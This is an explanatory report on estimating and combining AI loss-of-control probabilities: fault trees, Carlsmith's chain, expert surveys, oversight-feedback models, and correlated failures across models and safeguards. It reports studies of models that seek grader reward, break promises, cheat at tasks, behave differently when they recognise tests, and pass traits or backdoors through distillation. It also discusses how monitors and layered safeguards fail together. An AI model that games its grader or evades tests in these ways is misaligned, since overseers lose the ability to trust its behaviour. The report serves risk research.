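The Compton constant is also a probability per instance of the whole chain of oversight, a unit that is easy to overlook. If instances recur at an interval τ, and a failure in any of them is permanent, the chance of still being in control after a time *t* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*/τ</sup>, where *p* is the constant. With an illustrative *p* of 1%, this chance falls to half after 69 years if there is one instance a year, and in less than six years if there is one a month. The formula assumes that instances are independent, with the same probability of failure, as the naive formula for a single deployment does. If the 1% were instead the chance that the whole approach is unsound, repeating it would add little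 risk.

### A fault tree filled in by experts

Engineers use fault trees to work backwards from an accident, such as one in a nuclear reactor, to the failures that could cause it. A preprint posted in June 2026 applies the method to losing control of AI by 2070. It lists six threats, such as an AI system that improves itself rapidly or one that resists being switched off. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, and each barrier has a chance of failing.

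For deceptive AI, which hides its real goals until it can act on them, the starting probability is 20%. The barriers are training the AI to accept correction (which fails 60% of the time), monitoring (50%) and alignment techniques (45%). The risk from this threat is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%. The combined risk from all six threats is 12.4%.

The preprint then replaces each number with a range, such as 15% to 30% for the starting probability of deceptive AI, and draws 1,000 random combinations. The median result is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

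This interval is very narrow for a forecast about 2070 because the simulation draws all 23 inputs independently, so some high values cancel some low ones in almost every combination. Real errors probably don't cancel this way, because an expert who is too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about the others. The same tree gives about 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and about 30% with every input at the top. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, groups of related inputs move together, one group at a time. Moving just the six starting probabilities gives results from 8.2% to 17.9%.

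The interval therefore measures how much the result varies if the tree and the ranges are right. It doesn't account for a possible seventh threat, or for barriers that tend to fail together. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their separate rates allow, the central inputs would give about 38%.

Some agreement between the preprint and expert estimates was to be expected because many of the preprint's inputs come from those same estimates, yet it presents the agreement as reassuring. According to its notes on several barriers, no source states the failure rate, and the value is inferred from a more general remark.

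The preprint also mistakenly describes 1.85 out of 10 as the expected severity of the consequences if humans lose control, and concludes that measures to limit the damage would mostly work. Its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score is low mostly because that chance is low. Dividing by 12.8% to undo this gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences.

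### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of conditional probabilities is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Carlsmith gives a probability for each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070: 65%.
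2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, over $1 trillion in total: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

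The product is about 5%. For someone who takes the first step for granted, the probability is about 8%, the product of the other five.

Small changes to each step in a chain like this can greatly change the result. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, doubles the result to just over 10%. Carlsmith later revised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Long chains can also produce estimates that are too low if people forget that each step assumes the previous ones. For example, dangerous power-seeking is more likely than it seems today in a world where safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build.

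In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that the inputs to such a chain may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude, which would make averages misleading. Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. In an invented example where the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, a "typical" value on a logarithmic scale is 1.4%. But the chance that the catastrophe happens is the ordinary average, about 10%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the 10%, although Bates's way of presenting the uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to research, because it shows how much we could gain by finding out which case we are in.

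### Asking many people at once

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several versions of a question about AI risk. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a version that asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers, and either figure could be reported as what experts think.

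This version has no deadline. For another version, limited to the next 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%. A third version covered the same outcome, but only if it came about because humans could not control advanced AI, so it is the closest to loss of control. Its median was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Logically, the narrower outcome cannot be more likely, because the general question includes every case the narrower one covers. Different researchers answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control seems to have made the outcome sound more likely.

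Another survey question was about how good or bad the results would be if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The 38% is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the 5%. The paper also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could happen without loss of control.

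Who is asked matters even more than how the question is worded. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly changed version of the researchers' question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk from AI, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

Forecasting panels try to improve on surveys by making people explain and revise their answers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Superforecasters have excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but this is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting eight decades ahead. The tournament defined extinction as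 fewer than 5,000 survivors, so the forecasts exclude outcomes in which billions of people survive but have no say in how the world is run.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the question, and almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers can hardly count as 241 separate opinions, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including discussions of this question.

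### A model in which oversight can deteriorate

In the fault tree, monitoring has the same chance of failing no matter how many AI systems are hostile. That is unrealistic if AI systems do much of the monitoring. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a model in 2026 that tries to represent this feedback.

The model divides AI work on building future AI into two pools. Cooperative work improves oversight and tends to produce cooperative successors, while uncooperative work does the opposite. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

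A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows why the feedback matters. Suppose that in each generation 5% of cooperative work turns uncooperative, while the cooperative systems repair a fraction of the uncooperative work equal to 20% times their share of the workforce. The two effects balance when a quarter of the work is uncooperative. If the rate at which work turns uncooperative doubles to 10%, they balance at a half. If it reaches 20%, they never balance, and the uncooperative share keeps growing until it has taken over, because fewer and fewer cooperative systems remain to make repairs.

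In EleutherAI's full model, the central settings also lead to an uncooperative share of about 25%. This is a share of AI work, not a 25% chance of losing control. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, but calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. Halving the leakage would bring the share just under 10%, as would making detection and repair three to six times more effective.

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with randomly chosen settings. The fraction of runs that end above 10% could be called a probability, but it would depend on the ranges chosen for the settings, as the fault tree's result does. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. If only a fraction ever spreads, the uncooperative share stays small.

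The results about timing are probably more useful than the 25%. In the median run that goes wrong, uncooperative work reaches 20% about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much as people do to AI development, and in the fastest runs it takes about five months. No single event marks the loss of control, and every run that ends well has a counterpart that ends badly but looks almost the same to the people watching it.

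### Was Trinity a calculation of this kind?

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem and found this "incredibly unlikely", as he tells Horgan in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski and others then did a more thorough analysis before the Trinity test.

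The famous probability has a much weaker basis. It comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and accounts disagree on the number. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives it as three in a million, Horgan as one in three million, and Engels and colleagues as three in 100,000, 90 times Horgan's figure. Kent points out that Konopinski's analysis contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

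The physicists identified the only plausible mechanism and showed that it would not work, rather than calculating a small probability. The remaining risk was that they had missed something, and Konopinski's team mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed.

Nobody can do the same for AI, because there is no single mechanism to rule out. The six threats in the fault tree are quite different, and none has an equation like those for nuclear fusion. Unlike nitrogen, AI systems may also adapt to the people studying them, for example by behaving differently when they recognise a test.

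Trinity was also a single decision, and its result settled the question for bombs of that kind. Developers face a new decision with every more capable model, so a risk that is acceptable for one decision may be unacceptable for the whole series. Kent describes physicists who overlooked this accumulation of risk in a safety analysis of a particle collider. They put the chance of destroying the Earth during a ten-year run below one in 50 million, and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, so if the risk per run were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

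Defenders of these estimates can accept most of these criticisms and still want the numbers, because even a rough calculation forces people to write down assumptions that others can challenge. Tegmark told The Guardian that AI companies have to calculate the percentage and that "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". A critic of Carlsmith who thinks humanity would usually stop power-seeking systems in time can change the fifth step from 40% to 10% and see the total fall from about 5% to 1.3%. The critic and Carlsmith can then argue about that step instead of about whether they feel worried. EleutherAI similarly defends its model as a way to find out which uncertainties could reverse the prediction.

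This is a good reason to publish calculations, but not to publish percentages without them. Tegmark's 90% appeared in the press without a derivation, so readers can only guess at the assumptions behind it. A bare number can also stay in circulation for a long time. People still quote Compton's more than sixty years later, although he apparently never had a calculation behind it.

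## What makes different AI systems fail together?

The fault tree's estimate roughly triples if the safeguards against each threat fail together as often as they can. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. AI systems' failures are usually correlated because the systems have something in common. The table lists these links, starting with the closest.

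| What the systems share | What could fail together | What could weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Every copy that meets the same trigger | Different prompts and permissions, or a second model for some of the work |
| A base model | Every product and later model built on it | A different base model, or further training that removes the defect |
| One developer's training method | The developer's successive models, even on new base models | A change of method, or a model from another developer |
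| Industry-wide methods and data | Models from developers that never worked together | Different rewards, data or designs |
| Training data that another model wrote | The source model and the models trained on its outputs | Data from people or from an unrelated model |
| Evaluators or infrastructure | Tests, monitors or services at several companies | Separate evaluators and suppliers |

### Copies and relatives

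Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will probably make the others misbehave too. Buyers may not know that two models are near copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A firm that used one to check the other would have caught fewer than one mistake in a hundred.

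The study covers 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, against 12.7% for random picks. Pairs with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company 6.6 points more often. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed 97% of the time, and one of them seems to be a version of the other that can also read images.

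Insurers have also studied shared base models. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 study from the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, Li, Sarna and Lin further trained eight image-recognition models on each of four sets of pictures, such as satellite photographs and handwritten digits. Some base models gave lower error rates than others on all four sets. They did the same with language models on four text-sorting tasks. Error rates rose and fell together for the three tasks that involved judging sentiment or emotion, but less so for sorting news articles by topic.

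These correlations are between average error rates. A base model that does badly at one task tends to do badly at similar ones, which is useful for a buyer to know, but two products built on it could still fail on different days or for different reasons.

A shared base model also doesn't guarantee that models will behave alike after further training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 separate times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own reward for each answer. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one kind was a party loyalist, and another praised its own answers as complete and worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and models that set their own reward are unusually free to drift.

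### One developer's way of training

A developer who trains a new base model in the same way as an earlier one can give it the same fault. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied one such fault in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they want.

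The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They used saved stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and trained two copies of each stage on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise.

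Early in the run, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it had read in documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. Later in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gap is more informative than either figure alone because both sets of documents drew attention to honesty and probably made the model more honest overall.

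The gap also tended to grow across 14 coding tests that used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend varied from test to test. A version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat for reward shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. All the o3 stages also come from a single run, so they are only one observation of what the training method does. A second run with the same method might well produce the same tendency, but nobody has shown that it would.

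### Do separately trained models develop the same tendencies?

The evidence on reward-seeking in other developers' models is suggestive but mixed. Højmark and colleagues collect several signs of it. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader even though it wrote nothing about one. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the documents accompanying recent frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI as showing that these models cheat at tasks to score well. Cheating is weaker evidence than the o3 experiment, since a model can learn a trick that scores well without thinking about the grader.

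*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because the work was a training-course project and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in many ways.

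There is a theoretical reason to expect the tendency to spread. Guessing what the grader wants can earn reward in many kinds of task, while a trick that suits one kind of task earns reward only there. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if very rare at first, provided training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments like this one.

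If the toy model is right about diverse training, developers could give their models the same fault just by independently making their training more varied, even if they share no weights, code or data. But according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, it is far from certain that such motives will arise. Inoculation prompting might prevent them. This technique changes the instructions a model sees in training so that the rewarded behaviour is closer to what the developers asked for.

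A tendency shared by every model would not make them all fail at once. Two reward-seeking models with different graders could have quite different goals. They would be most likely to fail together if something removed the oversight of both, or if both graders had the same blind spot.

Ordinary mistakes are firmer evidence that separately trained models resemble each other. On Helm, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 points. Agreement rose by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, whichever companies they came from. Buying from two companies may therefore provide less independence as models improve. Part of the effect could come from the questions, since many that good models still get wrong may have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

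Shared data has a similar effect on much simpler systems. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict California house prices from the same public dataset. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlations among three quite different methods were strong, a term that usually means above 0.7.

### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and train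 the student on the rest. The student may then be much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between models that had started from different random weights. Their explanation was that training on a teacher's outputs pulls a student toward the teacher if both started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that a shared starting point is required. If so, a developer could protect a model from picking up traits this way by training it only on outputs from unrelated models.

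That protection now looks incomplete. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models, varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run only if the student favoured the animal more than all the control students, who had learned from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
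|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. In every row, far more runs beat the controls than chance would explain. A shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary for it. One student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points.

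Sharing a base model made almost no difference in a second experiment, which is closer to how companies now distil models. The student wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher had more influence than one built from the student's own base model. Some of this signal was fairly obvious, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. Removing the names sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it for one pair of models of different sizes.

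Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect. In their tests it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but only at some add-on sizes. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. But the effect is hard to predict for a commercial model because it depends so much on the training settings.

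Cleaning the data does not reliably remove the effect. Shuffling the numbers largely removed it in earlier studies of bigger models, but when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students from another model family, OLMo, acquired 5% to 36%.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains in which each model trains the next, and finds that a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly in later models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students sometimes acquire related traits as well as the teacher's own. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known fault could therefore miss other traits the student learned.

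### Tests that share the fault

An evaluator can fail together with the model it evaluates. The testing supplier Irregular linked break-ins at several developers, and Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to score some tests of that model's successor. When one model marks another's answers and both make the same mistake, the marker counts the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that each marker they tried overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

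They recommend checking each marker against known correct answers, separately for each model it marks. That works for a quiz, but loss of control has no known correct answers to check against, so a developer has to rely more on markers of different origins and on people reading the transcripts.

Reward-seeking would undermine the tests more thoroughly, because passing a safety test is one way to please a grader. Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 treat a choice between a user's preference and a grader's as a test, and side with the user for that reason. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because of this problem. Adding a second evaluator doesn't help much if the model recognises both tests.

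### From wrong answers to dangerous actions

None of these figures measures the correlation between serious failures, so none should be used for it in a calculation. Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. Both are wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 10% if their errors always coincide. In either case, they could give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

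Quiz errors also come mostly from gaps in knowledge or reasoning, while seeking power or sabotaging research is a different kind of fault. Two models could therefore make the same chemistry mistakes but have unrelated motives, or share few quiz errors but both have learned to please their graders.

The subliminal learning experiments are more relevant because they are about tendencies, but most of those tendencies are trivial. The students may not even have acquired a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiment can't distinguish a student that now likes owls from one that merely has owls in mind. The same paper notes that other researchers have transmitted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Backdoors would matter more for safety, but one that researchers plant on purpose is little evidence of how often dangerous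 traits arise by accident.

The broken promises in the o3 experiment are probably the most relevant result here, since the model knowingly acted against what its developers wanted. But this happened in a coding exercise, after researchers had given the model false beliefs, and no great harm was at stake. Inferring a correlation between catastrophes would require separate evidence that other systems have the same tendency, that the same circumstances would bring it out in all of them, and that their safeguards would miss it in the same way. The result would probably be a wide range instead of a single coefficient.

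### How much does diversity help?

Different systems sometimes fail separately. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on the same photographs, two networks of a type designed for images made similar errors, but these were largely unrelated to the other models' errors. Olmo did not show reward-seeking, which hints that problems with motives may also arise in some systems and not others.

Copies of the same model may not fail together if their prompts differ. Nief and colleagues used number lists to train a student model to prefer wolves, always with the same standard opening instructions. With those instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With the instructions left blank, the figure was 12.9%. Two companies could therefore run the same model and see very different behaviour. However, a safety test that used the wrong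 instructions would have missed the preference almost entirely.

Different kinds of safeguards can also make up for each other's failures. For instance, Anthropic's filters would have stopped a break-in that its transcript monitor would probably have missed. Limits on a system's tools help too, since an agent without network access can't break into another company's systems, whatever its reasoning.

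Using different models protects less against shared failures than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so some of the agreement may have been correct. But multiplying the firms' rejection rates would have underestimated the share of applicants rejected everywhere by a factor of about 60.

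Choosing models whose errors overlap least also tends to reduce accuracy, because those models are usually weaker. A developer choosing a monitor may have to decide between a strong model that makes the same mistakes as the agent and a weaker one that makes different mistakes.

Whether diversity among AI systems reduces risk depends on how the harm happens. Diversity helps when the systems serve as layers of protection and harm occurs only if every layer fails. If a single rogue system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, having many unrelated models creates more separate chances for one to go rogue, though it also makes it more likely that sound systems will remain to help contain it.

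### Why insurers worry about a few providers

Insurers have a financial reason to care about common causes of failure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that insurers can estimate it, that the largest possible loss is limited, and that losses are independent. The paper argues that many firms' dependence on a few AI models is the clearest new kind of risk at the edge of what private insurers can cover, because one fault at a model's developer could cause losses for many customers at once.

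Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%, so the insurer knows roughly how much money to hold. If every claim instead depends on the same provider's model, the insurer could collect premiums for decades without paying anything and then receive 1,000 claims at once. Its past records would be of little use for predicting that year or setting premiums.

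According to Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but can't readily price a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

Insurers may not know how exposed they are. Older policies for cyberattacks, professional errors or crime often don't mention AI but may still cover losses it causes. Some insurers have responded by writing policies for AI, and others by excluding it. The survey by Leung and colleagues relies on insurers' public statements, so it can't establish which claims they would pay. Whatever the wording of any one policy, an insurer can't solve the problem of a shared provider by signing up more customers who use the same model.

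## How do separate probabilities combine when failures are correlated?

The separate probabilities of losing control of AI determine the expected number of failures. They limit, but don't determine, the chance of at least one failure or of many at once.

### Limits that hold under any correlation

The chance that at least one system fails can't be smaller than the largest single probability, because whenever that system fails, at least one has failed. It can't be larger than the sum of the probabilities either, because the sum counts every joint failure more than once. For systems with failure probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>,

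max(*p*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *p*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, *p*<sub>1</sub> + ... + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

The chance is at its upper limit when no two systems ever fail together, and at its lower limit when the others fail only if the least reliable one also fails. The formula for independent failures, 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)...(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>), always gives a result between the two. In the earlier example of five developers with a 10% risk each, the limits are 10% and 50%. The chance is 10% with the flaw shared by all five, and 41% if their failures are independent.

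These limits are called the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, and there are similar ones for the chance that at least *k* systems fail. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) derives the tightest possible versions. If *n* systems each fail with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* fail is at most *np*/*k*, because each such occasion contributes at least *k* failures to the expected total of *np*. The lower limit is usually zero.

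With unequal probabilities, the upper limit can be much lower than this. Suppose two systems each have a 1% risk and a third has a 50% risk. Dividing the sum by two gives an upper limit of 26% on the probability that at least two fail together. But any two failures must include one of the 1% systems, so the true limit is 2%.

The limits require no assumptions about why systems fail, but they can be very far apart. In the report's opening example of 600 deployments with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

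### Twenty systems with a 1% risk each

Suppose 20 AI systems each have a 1% chance of failing within a year. The table shows what this could mean for all 20 together. All the numbers are invented, and the expected number of failures is 0.2 in every case.

| How the failures are related | At least one fails | At least five fail | All 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.2% | 1.4 in a million | 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> |
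| A shared flaw has a 2% chance of existing and makes each system fail half the time | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 in 52 million |
| Four base models with five systems on each, and the five always fail together | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One base model, and all 20 always fail together | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Limits under any correlation | 1% to 20% | 0% to 4% | 0% to 1% |

The shared flaw makes a year with any failure about nine times less likely than it would be under independence, but makes a year with at least five failures about 14,500 times more likely. Assuming independence gives close to the highest possible probability of at least one failure but close to the lowest for a mass failure, so it is a cautious assumption only when estimating the first.

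For decades, nuclear engineers have used a model like the one in the shared-flaw row. *Estimators for the binomial failures rate common-cause model*, a report from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, describes a system of components hit by random shocks. Each component has the same probability of failing when a shock hits, and can also fail without one. When only one component fails, engineers may be unable to tell whether a shock caused it. AI developers have the same difficulty, because a single break-in might be an isolated mistake or the first sign of a flaw in every copy.

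Even weak correlation can make mass failures much more likely. Suppose the flaw has a 20% chance of existing and, if it exists, gives each system only a 5% chance of failing, so each system's risk is still 1%. The correlation between any two systems' failures is only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means they always fail together. But the chance of at least five failures is about 1 in 1,900, nearly 380 times the figure for independent systems.

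A single correlation coefficient isn't enough to calculate the risk, however. An analyst also needs to know which systems share which weaknesses. With four base models, the average correlation between pairs of systems is 0.21, compared with 0.49 for the 2% shared flaw. Yet five or more failures are about twice as likely with the four base models, because their failures come in groups of exactly five.

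### Is one failure enough?

If one rogue system could cause a permanent loss of control, the 20 systems would be safer with the shared flaw, at 2% instead of 18.2%. If it took five rogue systems, they would be far safer with independent failures.

In practice, the chance of recovering probably depends on how many systems fail. A mass failure from the shared flaw is about nine times less likely than an isolated failure among independent systems, so the shared flaw is worse only if a mass failure is more than about nine times as likely to become permanent. If 1% of isolated failures and 50% of mass failures became permanent, the overall risk would be about 0.18% with independent systems and 1% with the shared flaw.

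Whether diversity among AI models makes the world safer depends on how well the world could recover from failures, as well as on how probable they are. A mass failure would leave fewer unaffected systems to help with the response, but if all the failing systems are copies of one model, its developer might be able to stop them all by withdrawing it.

Adding more systems does not average out the risk from a shared flaw. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for a measure that banks use, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For a large fleet with the 2% flaw, their formula implies that an average of 20% of the systems fail in the worst 5% of years, however many systems there are. If the failures were independent, the figure would approach 1% as the fleet grew. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a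 personal capacity.

There is a similar floor for less dramatic errors. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average of *N* equally variable quantities:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ<sup>2</sup>/*N* + ρσ<sup>2</sup>,

where σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of each one and ρ is their average correlation. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second doesn't. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. For a single model, this part had a variance of 0.021. Averaging any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010, or about half.

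The same study shows that correlated behaviour can help or harm, depending on whether the shared information is right. In a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same commentary, which wrongly claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience.

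### Safeguards, where every layer has to fail

With layered safeguards, harm occurs only if every layer fails, so positive correlation between failures always increases the risk. The chance that all layers fail can't exceed the failure rate of the most reliable layer. For example, three layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent. With correlation, that figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

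Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, gives a more useful limit that allows for a common cause. Let γ be the largest plausible probability of a condition that could defeat every layer at once. If the layers fail independently when that condition is absent, with probabilities ε<sub>1</sub> to ε<sub>*n*</sub>, then

P(all layers fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ)ε<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>2</sub>...ε<sub>*n*</sub>.

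With three layers that each fail 10% of the time and a γ of 1%, the limit is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. This is about 11 times the 0.1% for independent layers, and almost all of it comes from γ.

Adding layers hardly helps. Going from three layers to six improves the independent calculation from 0.1% to one in a million, but improves the limit with a common cause only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Halving γ instead reduces that limit to 0.6%. A developer with four such layers would need to show that γ is below about 0.09% to show that all the layers fail together less than 0.1% of the time. If γ is above 0.1%, no number of extra layers can meet that target.

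Eslamimehr recommends estimating γ from exercises in which testers attack the safeguards. This could work if the common cause of failure is a prompt worded to get past every filter, because testers can try thousands of prompts. It works less well if the common cause is a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

If two layers each fail 10% of the time, both fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.1 raises the probability that both fail from 1% to 1.9%.

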